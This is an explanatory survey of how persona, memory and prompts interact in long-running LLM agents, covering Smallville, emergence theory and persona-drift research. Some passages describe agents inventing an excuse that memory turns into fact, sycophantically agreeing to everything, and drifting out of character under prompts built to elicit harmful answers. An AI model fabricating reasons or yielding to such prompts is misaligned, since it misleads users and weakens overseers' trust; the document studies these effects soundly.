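# Persona, memory and prompts in long-running LLM agents: how they combine to produce behaviour nobody specified

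## What a long-running agent is made of, and what counts as emergent behaviour

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model's output can trigger actions, such as sending a message, changing a file or moving a character around a simulated town, and the result is returned to the model as more text to continue. Many agents stop when their task ends, but a long-running agent continues for hours, days or months, usually under one name and with notes that last from one session to the next. People use them as personal assistants, and researchers put dozens of them into a shared world to see what sort of society they form.

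Long-running agents sometimes behave in ways that nobody instructed them to. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes an always-on assistant named Paul that one day began to refer to Paul as somebody else. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifty agents, free to talk to whomever they liked, began by talking widely and settled into a few steady pairs. Researchers tend to call such behaviour "emergent", a word that covers several different claims, some much easier to support than others. Telling these claims apart requires knowing how an agent gets from one step to the next.

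### One turn of the loop

A long-running agent is built around a language model that keeps no memory between calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a, leaving the model unchanged. The model can use an earlier question only if the new prompt includes it. The harness is the software that adds this earlier text, calls the model, runs its tools and stores its notes. The textbook defines an agent as the model plus the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, gives the harness more emphasis, arguing that an agent is better understood as a model operating inside a harness than as a model with accessories. This seems right for anything that lasts longer than one exchange, since whatever reaches the model from earlier exchanges comes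 through the harness.

At each turn the harness joins several pieces of text into the context, which is the model's only input. The persona describes who the agent is, including its name, traits, history and role. Without a persona, the model uses its default assistant character, the identity and manner it learned in training. The task prompt describes what the agent should do. The context also includes memory, which is text stored outside the context and read back in later, and the recent conversation. The persona usually sits in the system prompt, a block at the start of the context that developers train models to treat as more authoritative than ordinary messages. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt from six parts: identity, memory, guidance on tools, facts about the machine it runs on, rules of behaviour, and skills.

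The chat window doesn't show any of this assembly. Fraile Navarro placed a logging program between a harness and its model to measure what the harness sent. The system prompt was 44,654 characters long in the first request but only 27,478 in the second, because the harness had left out the persona and the instructions that came with it. The second request still included the whole 21-message conversation, and a user scrolling back through the chat would not have seen that anything was missing.

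*Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) distinguishes two ways memory can enter the context. A retrieval module can insert stored passages that match the current prompt without the agent's involvement, or the agent can decide to open a file. In the second case, a persona may influence which notes the agent looks up as well as which notes it writes.

The model then samples. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, draws one, and repeats, so the same context can give different outputs on different occasions. Calling the output at turn t "y(t)", and what the agent observes afterwards (a reply, a tool's result, somebody's post) "o(t)", one turn comes to two lines:

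y(t) is drawn from p(y | persona, task, memory(t), conversation(t))

memory(t+1) = f(memory(t), y(t), o(t))

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a formula of the same form. The model samples an action given the task, the interaction history, a working state and a selection of stored skills, and the environment returns an observation. The formula has no separate term for a persona.

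Harnesses differ in what f does. Some log everything. In Alisch and colleagues' harness, the agent writes its own notes when it chooses to. Other designs add a periodic step called reflection, in which the agent summarises its memories and stores the summary as a new one. The choice matters because the context has a maximum size (65,536 tokens, or text fragments, for those fifty agents). Old conversation eventually has to be shortened or dropped, and then most of what remains from last week is what the agent wrote down about it.

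With several agents, the loop also runs through other agents. If the agents are numbered 1 to n, agent 3's observation o contains the outputs y of any agents that wrote to it or posted where it could read. Those outputs came from contexts that may have contained agent 3's earlier messages, so agent 3 can end up reading its own remark as reworded by another agent.

### Three turns in a reading club

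Suppose an agent called Ines belongs to an online reading club. Its persona is "Ines, a careful and well-liked librarian." Its task prompt is an instruction to take part in the club and keep notes on whatever may matter later. Its memory is empty.

On the first turn, another agent, Oskar, asks whether Ines could host a reading on Thursday. The model samples a polite half-refusal, saying that Thursday might be tight because the catalogue has got a bit behind. No catalogue exists, but the reply is plausible because librarians in the model's training text have catalogues and people who turn down invitations give reasons. Suppose this reply comes up in one sample out of ten, and in the other nine Ines agrees to Thursday. The agent then stores the note "Told Oskar the catalogue is behind."

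The next morning, with no new messages from anyone, a heartbeat starts the agent's second turn. A heartbeat is an automatic message that the harness sends at intervals. Yesterday's conversation is no longer in the context, but the note is, a few lines below the word "careful". As a careful librarian would, the agent acts on the backlog, telling the whole club that readings are off until the catalogue is in order. It then updates the note: "Catalogue backlog. Readings suspended." The update drops the words "a bit" and leaves no sign that the backlog began as an excuse.

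On the third turn, Oskar, whose memory now contains the line "Ines is swamped", offers to find volunteers. In Ines's context this looks like independent confirmation, although it stems from the first remark. Ines accepts and draws up a rota.

By this point, the reading club has stopped reading to catalogue books it does not own. The backlog appears only in the agent's memory, where the agent itself put it, and not in the persona or the task prompt. On the invented odds, this happens in one club out of ten. Someone who saw only this club could not tell whether librarian personas tend to bring readings to a halt or whether this club was unlucky. Alisch and colleagues criticise most published work on simulated societies for the same reason. It relies on a single run, meaning one complete execution from the starting conditions, and a single run cannot show whether a result is a regularity or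 an accident.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls the suspended reading club emergent might mean that it surprised them. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues ask students, under the heading of emergent behaviour, whether their simulated agents did anything surprising that neither the personality nor the architecture explicitly specified. This question combines two claims, that the behaviour surprised an observer and that it was not explicitly specified. Surprise depends on what the observers expected, and it wears off by the second viewing. An instruction that everyone had forgotten writing can also cause plenty of surprise.

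A better claim is that no component's text specifies the behaviour, because anyone can check this by reading the persona, the task prompt and the memory files. But nobody can read the model that way, and its habits from training appear whatever the persona is. *MicroVerse* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own identities, describes a ruthless character who makes a kind remark. The remark may come from the model's prior leanings and need not show that the character has adapted. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) deals mainly with emergence in the sense of abilities that appear as models grow, but one of its conclusions applies here too. The more information about the world language already holds, the weaker the claim that a model trained on language has produced something new. An agent's excuse about a backlog, for example, is weak evidence of something new because the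 training text contains many such excuses. The obvious check is to run the model with no persona and no memory and count how often the behaviour still appears.

A third claim is that the components combined, so that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Testing this takes an experiment that switches the components on and off, because reading files cannot settle it. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) would reserve the word "emergence" for a related claim about synergy, which is information about an outcome that several sources carry jointly and none carries alone. They object, fairly, that informal claims of emergence have no common criterion, so nobody can compare or properly dispute them.

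"Emergent" can also describe something that is true of a group but not of any single member. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which each household moves when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. A mixed neighbourhood can end up segregated, a description that makes no sense for a single household. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt this model with LLM agents. But a group-level fact does not by itself show that the members influenced one another. In another of the paper's simulations, a rule meant to spread cooperation by example could change contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so contagion could not explain that change. Different rules can also produce the same collective pattern, so the cause cannot be identified from the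 pattern alone.

Each of these claims can be true without the other. The average age of a club describes the group and perhaps no member, but it surprises nobody. A persona and a memory may also combine strongly in a single agent that belongs to no group. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), an essay on social simulation, claims that "Emergence is cheap". Simple rules produced intricate patterns long before language models, and LLM populations produce them too. The essay argues that the agents in these populations have nothing at stake. Cooperation and the enforcement of norms presuppose agents that could gain by acting against the group, so a pattern may look like a norm in a population where no agent had anything to lose by ignoring it.

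### Bedau's weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau gives a more exact definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system made of small parts, with a rule, which he calls the microdynamic, that fixes how the states of the parts change from one step to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation", which means running the system step by step.

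Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives when two or three are. The entire future of some starting patterns is easy to work out, but Bedau knew of no way to find out whether a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows forever except to run it. He contrasts this kind of emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole has a causal power over its parts that nothing in the parts accounts for, and which he calls "uncomfortably like magic".

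The definition fits LLM agents even though they sample their outputs, because Bedau counts each chance event in a non-deterministic system as one more external condition. Ines's excuse about the catalogue is such an event. The whole history of the club can be derived from the model, the harness, the starting texts and a record of every random draw, but only by running the system. Bedau insists that the definition depends on which derivations exist, not on what observers know, and that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the system.

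Nearly everything an agent society does passes the test for weak emergence, though. Perhaps an agent whose persona includes an instruction to open each message with "Good morning" is predictable enough to fail. Almost anything else that fifty agents do over several days will pass, including a pile of unrelated small talk. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* raises a general form of this worry and adds the condition that the large-scale state must be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than the full record captures it. This condition excludes the pile of small talk but still admits "The club stopped reading". A freak event in one run and a pattern that recurs in every run can both meet the amended definition. Bedau calls the recurring kind a weakly emergent law, which nobody could derive without simulations from many starting conditions. Neither the original definition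 nor the amended one requires that the persona and the memory combined to produce the result.

### Measuring a combination

That requires at least four conditions. Suppose an experimenter is studying how often the agent turns down invitations, and runs it with and without the librarian persona, in each case with and without the backlog note in its memory. The figures are invented and give the share of turns on which the agent declines.

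| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Without the persona | 5% | 15% |
| With the persona | 10% | 60% |

The persona alone adds 5 points to the baseline, and the note alone adds 10. If the two effects simply added up, the agent with both would decline on 5 + 5 + 10 = 20% of turns. It declines on 60%. The remaining 40 points are the interaction effect, the part of the joint effect that is left once the separate effects have been added up. In one line:

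60 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 40

The 5 comes back in at the end because subtracting both single-component figures takes the baseline away twice.

A large joint figure does not guarantee that persona and memory are working together. If the persona alone had produced 60%, the note alone 60% and the two together 62%, the sum would be 62 − 60 − 60 + 5 = −53. Either component would have been nearly enough by itself, and adding the other would have changed almost nothing. Someone who tested only the agent with both components would see about the same figure in the two cases and might conclude each time that persona and memory were working together.

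The answer also depends a little on whether the effects are added or multiplied. If the persona doubles the baseline rate and the note triples it, the combined rate should be 20% by addition and 30% by multiplication. An observed rate of 30% would then be an interaction of 10 points by the first method and no interaction by the second. A rate of 60% would be an interaction by either method, which is a reason to trust large interactions more than small ones.

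Whether we count turns or runs matters more. If the agent refuses in 60 per cent of turns, the refusals could be scattered through every run. Or the agent could have declined once in six of ten runs, written that down and declined every time after, while never starting in the other four. The memory loop makes the second pattern entirely possible, and in that case thousands of turns amount to only ten observations. Wording matters too. Liu and colleagues found that different phrasings of one rule, about disliking unequal outcomes, could push a group's contributions in opposite directions, so results from a single persona text may not hold for other descriptions of the same character.

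One crossed experiment of this kind, by Fraile Navarro, varied whether the harness kept sending the persona and what sort of conversation came before, and found that how well the agent kept its identity depended on the two jointly. The experimenter there controlled when the persona was present, and in the reading-club table the experimenter supplied the note, whereas a long-running agent writes its own notes. Applying the second formula repeatedly, back to the first turn, shows that memory(t) depends on every earlier output, each of which the model sampled with the persona in its context. The persona therefore affects behaviour both directly and through everything it has caused the agent to write down.

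This creates problems for two of the four cells. If the persona is removed at the start, the agent will have different notes after a week, so comparing it with an agent that kept its persona mixes both factors. Liu and colleagues compare each rule with a matched baseline that keeps the model, the agents' profiles, the world, the starting conditions and the schedule of interaction the same. When agents keep memories, this kind of comparison measures the total effect of adding a text, including any effect through memory. That total is useful, but it doesn't separate the text's direct effect from its effect through memory. The cell for memory without persona is even more problematic, because it is unclear whose memory should go in it. Alisch and colleagues call the two "coupled rather than independent factors" for this reason, and suggest that an agent with an anxious persona would be more likely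 to record being ignored than one that cares only about its task.

The closest thing to a remedy is a transplant, in which the experimenter gives one agent another's persona or memory and changes nothing else. This breaks the link between persona and memory from then on. But the donor's persona has already shaped what its notes include and their tone, so when a transplanted memory changes the recipient's behaviour, some of the change may be due to the donor's persona.

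## Smallville: twenty-five characters with memories in a simulated town

In Smallville, the best-known society of LLM agents, persona and memory start out as the same text. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put twenty-five characters in this simulated town, which has a cafe, a bar, a college and a few shops, and ran it for two days of game time. Every character used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the run cost thousands of dollars in model calls. The team wanted believable characters for games and for trying out social software before real people use it. According to Stanford HAI's *computational agents exhibit believable humanlike behavior*, Park regards the agent architecture as the team's main technical contribution. Later simulations borrow heavily from the design. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) credits Smallville with pioneering LLM-driven social simulation,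 and MicroVerse's agents, like Smallville's, reflect on their memories.

### How a character gets through the day

Park and colleagues wrote one paragraph about each character. In John Lin's, he runs the pharmacy, loves his family and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The harness splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory. When a prompt needs a short description of John, the harness looks up memories about his core characteristics, his occupation and how he feels about his recent progress. The model summarises them, and the harness adds his name, age and traits. The harness rebuilds this summary at intervals, so by the second day the lookup can return newer memories in place of the original phrases. Park and colleagues expected the summary to change as memories accumulated, and John's behaviour to change with it.

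The memories sit in what they call the memory stream, a list of plain-English records, each with the time of its creation and the time of its last retrieval. Most are observations, meaning things the agent did or saw, such as Isabella Rodriguez setting out pastries or a refrigerator standing empty. The stream soon outgrows the context. The harness therefore scores every record against the current situation and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit:

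score = a × recency + b × importance + c × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the record was last retrieved. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the record is created (cleaning a room got 2, asking a crush out on a date got 8). For relevance, the harness converts the record and the current situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It then rescales each measure so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest 1.

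Suppose Maria Lopez, a student and regular customer, walks into Isabella's cafe, and Isabella's stream holds only three records. The figures are invented.

| Record | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled recency + importance + relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out the pastries | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Planning a Valentine's Day party | 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.67 + 1.00 + 0.60 | 2.27 |
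| Maria studying for a chemistry test | 30 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.00 + 0.20 + 1.00 | 1.20 |

The raw recency values are 0.995, 0.951 and 0.860, and the middle one becomes 0.67 because it lies about two thirds of the way from the lowest to the highest. The party ranks first, although the record about the pastries is more recent and the one about the chemistry test is more relevant to Maria. If only one record fits into the context, Isabella's next remark to Maria will probably be about the party.

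Retrieving a record also resets its recency. An hour later, with the same situation and no new records, the party record would score 2.60, because it would now be the most recently retrieved of the three. An important memory that keeps matching the situation therefore tends to stay near the top, so Isabella can bring up the party all day without an instruction to keep mentioning it.

Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which takes 76 events rated 2 or 19 events rated 8. In practice, the agents reflected two or three times a day. The harness shows the model the agent's 100 latest records and asks for three high-level questions that those records could answer. It retrieves memories for each question, then asks the model for insights and the records that support them. The harness adds the insights to the stream, where later reflections can build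 on them. Unlike the notes Ines kept in the reading club, the insights include pointers to their evidence.

In one example, Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflections, the agent chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour whom Klaus often passed but hardly knew. With reflections, it chose Maria, because its memory stream now recorded that they both cared about research.

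Planning keeps each agent's day coherent. Each morning, the model drafts five to eight blocks of activity from the character's summary and the previous day, then breaks them into hours and finally into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, then again at 12:30 and one. Plans also go into the memory stream, and agents can change them midway. At every step, the harness prompts the model to decide whether the agent should react to what it has just seen or carry on. If two agents talk, the model writes each line using a summary of what the speaker remembers about the other.

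### The Valentine's Day party

Isabella owns Hobbs Cafe, and her agent began with an intent to hold a party there from five to seven on 14 February. She invited friends and customers as she ran into them. She decorated the cafe on the afternoon of the 13th, and Maria agreed to help. That night Maria invited her crush, Klaus, and he accepted. Five agents came at five o'clock the next day, including Maria and Klaus.

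Park and colleagues wrote in more of this than their abstract suggests. There they credit a single notion, that one agent wants to throw a party, and list the agents asking each other out among the results. But they acknowledge in the body of the paper that Maria's description included her crush on Klaus, so the date was seeded too. A tutorial also called *Generative Agents* prints Isabella's stored profile, which describes her as "friendly, outgoing, hospitable" and as someone who loves to make people feel welcome. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which reworks the system to run more cheaply, describes her plan as hosting the party and inviting as many people as possible. If the seed text included that second part, it came close to instructing her to send the invitations. A fair amount was still not written in, including whom she would meet, that Maria would help with the decorations,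 that Klaus would say yes and which five agents would come.

At the end, the team asked all twenty-five agents whether they knew about the party and about Sam Moore's candidacy for mayor, and checked each "yes" against the conversation in which the agent had heard the news. Knowledge of the party had spread from Isabella alone to thirteen agents (52%), and knowledge of the candidacy, which Park and colleagues had given only to Sam, had reached eight (32%). None of the agents who said yes had made it up.

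These numbers are less striking than they look. Going from one agent to thirteen takes fewer than four doublings, and going from one to eight takes three, in a town where agents spend two days meeting in the same few places. *Affordable Generative Agents* reports a similar spread of news with its cheaper design. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) goes further and replaces each LLM agent with a model of a few parameters, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand sampled decisions. It reports reproducing eight LLM simulations this way, including Smallville. If so, the head counts may depend rather little on what made each character distinctive.

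Itkin's screen for group-level results tests whether agents with no behavioural content also produce those results, much like the no-persona check on a single model. A much-cited result from EconAgent, a simulated economy of LLM households, failed this screen because it followed from the simulation's bookkeeping. Park and colleagues do not report a run of Smallville with blank personas.

Seven of the twelve agents who heard about the party from others stayed away. In interviews, three of them mentioned conflicts (Rajiv, a painter, was busy with an upcoming show), while the other four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. These answers may be no more reliable than Ines's excuse about the catalogue. The plans stored in each agent's memory would be better evidence of why they stayed away.

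Park and colleagues also counted acquainted pairs, meaning pairs in which each agent, when asked, knew of the other. The network's density, which is the share of all possible pairs that are acquainted, rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Twenty-five agents form 300 possible pairs, so the number of acquainted pairs rose from about 50 to 222. Only six of the 453 answers about other agents were hallucinated. All these figures come from one run.

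*Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the party with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, in three pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair shared the same simulated day of 13 February. That night, the agents in one run read a news article about a swine flu epidemic and reflected on it before planning the next day. In those runs, an average of 1.33 agents came to the cafe, fewer than in the runs without the article, though the number varied a good deal from run to run. This controlled comparison shows that one text can change what a whole town does. It did not vary the personas, so it cannot show whether some characters respond to the news differently because of who they are.

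The rerun also revealed that the harness could fall back on a hard-coded option, such as visiting the park, when the model returned an invalid answer. A character's visit to the park might therefore result from an error rather than the model's choice. Choi and colleagues fixed this by forcing the model to answer in a set format. For deciding whether to start a conversation, they also replaced the yes-or-no question with a probability, because small changes in the prompt had too much influence on the original answer.

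### What the judges ranked

In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues removed parts of the architecture to see what got worse, a method called ablation. They interviewed agents at the end of the two days about themselves, their memories, their plans, how they would react to surprises and what they thought of others. Each agent answered four times, once with its full memory stream and three times with parts of it withheld. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay of the agent's life wrote a fifth set of answers in character. One hundred judges ranked the five sets by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

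| Condition | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observation, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers are a modest benchmark. Four of their twenty-five sets of answers were so poor that other workers had to redo them.

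The result supports the claim that access to these memories makes an agent's answers more believable. It does not measure an interaction effect between persona and memory, because no condition changed the persona while leaving the memories alone. It also cannot fully separate the effects of the three kinds of memory. Removing planning lowered believability by 1.24 points, but the only agents tested this way had already lost their reflections, so planning might matter more or less to an agent that still has its reflections.

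Park and colleagues also removed the components only for the interviews, after all the agents had lived through the two days with the full architecture. They did this because separate simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare. The ablation therefore does not show whether a town without reflection would have held a party.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) objects to the common inference that a simulation is trustworthy because its agents are believable. An agent can give convincing answers in an interview even if the simulated society around it works nothing like a real one. The paper cites a review in which 22 of 35 LLM social simulations relied mainly on believability for validation.

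### Embellished memories and good manners

The agents' memories failed in several ways. Rajiv said he hadn't followed the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was unsure whether there was a party, because the harness had retrieved one memory and missed the other. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was running, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's training data about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

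Agents made some mistakes about places. They walked into shops after closing time. They also walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom meant for one person, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several. As they learned about more places, some began having lunch at the bar, which Park and colleagues had meant for the evening.

The agents were also very polite. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him it had been good talking to him. Park and colleagues suspect that this came from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests helpfully. Other agents suggested that Isabella hold a Shakespeare reading and a networking event at her party. Neither matched her interests, but she rarely said no. Eventually, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

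This seems a better candidate for a combined effect than the party. Isabella's persona is hospitable, and the model tends to agree with people. The memory stream also keeps the suggestions she has accepted, and the harness may use them to build her next summary. Any one of these could push her towards literature. Testing whether they interact would require at least a less hospitable Isabella and a version of her memory without the suggestions.

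### The objection from modelling principles

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, argue that realistic conversation can make a social simulation less useful. A model explains something by leaving most things out. Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads, in which the share of the population that adopts at time t is

f(t) = [p + q × F(t)] × [1 − F(t)]

F(t) is the share of the population that has already adopted, p is the effect of advertising and q is the influence of other adopters. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% of the population adopts at the start. Once half have adopted, the rate is (0.01 + 0.075) × 0.5 = 4.25%. Raising p speeds up early adoption, while raising q steepens the later part of the curve, so a researcher can see what caused a change.

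They then imagine rebuilding this model with a hundred LLM agents, including Novy, who loves gadgets, and Stony, who distrusts them. One step of the model often stands for a year, but a conversation lasts minutes, so a single chat has to represent a year's change of mind. Left alone, Novy and Stony may discuss the weather or never stop talking, so the researcher has to limit their turns and set the topic. If the prompt tells them to decide by counting how many friends have adopted, the conversation becomes unnecessary. Stony should remain recognisably cautious, but decades of evidence should eventually change his mind. At the end, the researcher has a curve and many transcripts, but no equivalent of p or q to adjust.

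Zeng and colleagues ran no simulation, and not all of their five dilemmas apply to Smallville. Its conversations take place in something like natural time, one of the conditions under which they think LLM agents work well. The conflict between a stable role and a changing one does apply, as Isabella's new love of literature suggests. Zeng and colleagues recommend LLM agents for role play, training and the study of arguments, but consider them weak tools for explaining how individual behaviour produces a pattern in a group.

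In defence of LLM simulations, *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) argues that rule-based agents miss how adaptable and varied people are. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) points to situations too large, complex or ethically sensitive to study directly. Neither fully answers the objection from Zeng and colleagues, who accept that LLM agents are flexible but criticise the drawbacks of that flexibility.

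The swine flu experiment is a stronger answer because Choi and colleagues could vary the news article and count the outcome without interpreting transcripts. Zeng and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case when they say LLM simulations lack clear experimental levers. But varying the article doesn't reveal why the agents responded as they did. They said in interviews that they were avoiding disease, but the model's training data presumably included many accounts of people staying at home during epidemics.

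The defenders also disagree about how much to claim. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) aims for data that researchers could use as if it came from human subjects. Believable interviews cannot show that a simulation meets that standard. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) sets the more modest goals of finding patterns and generating hypotheses, and warns that LLM agents tend towards an "average persona" and vary too little in their behaviour. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) accepts that such agents may add realism, but lists sensitivity to prompts and the effects of alignment training among the new sources of uncertainty.

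Much of this dispute is about whether simulated towns resemble human ones. Someone who only wants to know how LLM agents behave can ignore that question, but still needs a way to change one component at a time. In Smallville, rewriting one phrase in the paragraph describing a character changes both the persona and the memory stream.

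## Long conversations that pull a model away from its persona

Persona drift occurs when a model's behaviour moves away from its assigned persona, or from its default assistant character if it has none. It is simplest to study in an ordinary chat, where the persona stays in the system prompt and only the conversation grows. A chat has no memory stream, so persona and memory are not entangled as they are in Smallville.

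### Drift within eight rounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, let two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. They worked mainly with LLaMA2-chat-70B, now several generations old. One copy might have instructions to reply in French and the other to be very happy. To test the French speaker after a given number of rounds, they replaced its partner's latest message with a set question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by estimating how likely it was to be in French.

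Over 200 conversations of eight rounds each, the average score fell as the conversation continued. The chatbot also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Li and colleagues then gave the partner an empty system prompt and concluded that the partner's instructions were not the cause of the drift. Only one of their five kinds of system prompt described a character. The others set a language, an answer format, a multiple-choice task or some facts to remember, so the result concerns instructions in general, including personas.

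They propose that the cause is a decline in attention to the system prompt, an explanation later papers often repeat. Before each new token, each of the model's many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then passes on a weighted average of information from those tokens. The system prompt's share of a head's attention, written π, is the sum of the weights on the prompt's tokens. If a head spread its attention evenly, a prompt of 100 tokens would have a share of 50% in a context of 200 tokens and 5% in a context of 2,000. As the conversation grew, it would contribute more to each new word and the persona would contribute less.

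In the measurements, however, π stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a message and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues explain this geometrically. The model represents each token as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. They show that in a simplified transformer, the model's own tokens stay within the narrow range of directions that the prompt set, while text from a partner can widen that range.

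The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than its popularity suggests. The plotted decline comes from 12 conversations and a single attention head in LLaMA2-7B, which is a tenth the size of the 70B model that drifted. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that drift and declining attention occur together. They then tested an intervention called split-softmax, which replaces π, the share of attention on the system prompt, with π to the power k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%, and the share for the rest of the context falls from 90% to 68%. Split-softmax made the 70B model follow its instructions better but somewhat lowered its score on a general-knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation and worse early on.

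An intervention is better evidence than a correlation, but extra attention to an instruction might improve obedience even if something other than declining attention had weakened it. Declining attention to a persona also cannot explain drift in a model that has no persona in its context.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of drift in *The Assistant Axis*. They looked for the default assistant character inside three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At each layer, a model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The team wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and collected 1,200 answers per role to questions chosen to reveal differences in character. A second model discarded answers that did not take on the role. The team then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one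 vector per role, and used the same procedure without a role to get a vector for the default character.

The Assistant Axis is the default vector minus the average of the role vectors. It lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. That direction runs from bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to consultants, reviewers and evaluators at the other. Projecting the activations of any new answer onto the axis gives a number for how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

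To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues pushed activations along it. When a prompt cast Qwen as a debugger and asked its name, the model normally answered that it was Qwen. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing much further tended to make models mystical or theatrical.

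The team then simulated conversations in four domains: coding, writing, therapy and philosophical discussion of AI. Each domain had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another model played the user, and the model under study had no system prompt. All three models studied drifted well away from the assistant end in therapy and philosophy, whichever of three models played the user, but they barely moved in coding and writing.

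The difference seems to come from what the user asks for at each turn. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept the model near its default character. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experience and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. A coding conversation consists mostly of the first kind of message, so its messages keep prompting the model to act as an assistant.

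Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its earlier position. Drift would then come more from a series of requests that each lead away from the assistant than from gradual erosion, and a coding question in the middle of a therapy conversation should bring the model most of the way back. Their regressions don't fully settle this, because they predict position from the message alone and don't include the model's earlier position as a predictor. The user's messages also depend on what the model has already said, as the paper points out.

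Distance along the axis is only a rough guide to harm. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues put Qwen in a role for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the assistant end, the more harmful its reply to the question tended to be, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. But the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from that end, and the demon gave more harmful replies.

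Their remedy, activation capping, sets a floor τ on the projection:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ the projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the bracket comes to −2 and the formula adds 2 units of v. If the projection is 6, nothing changes. Capping a band of layers in Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to talk the model out of its character, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Capping suits a product that should always be an assistant. It would presumably make things worse for Isabella in Smallville, whose agent already behaved like an assistant by agreeing to everything.

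### Real coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, which may work for hours. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, from 29 donors. Their main comparison uses one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At twelve points in that session, they copied the context, told the model to set the coding aside and asked it an unrelated question. They then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence later ones.

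One question is about the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model may reply that it has no preferences, but after the coding session it may say Python and praise the instant feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). As a control, Ding and colleagues gave each model a conversation of the same length and turn structure, filled with meaningless Lorem ipsum-style text. The drift gap is the score after this filler minus the score after the real session, which removes any effect of length alone.

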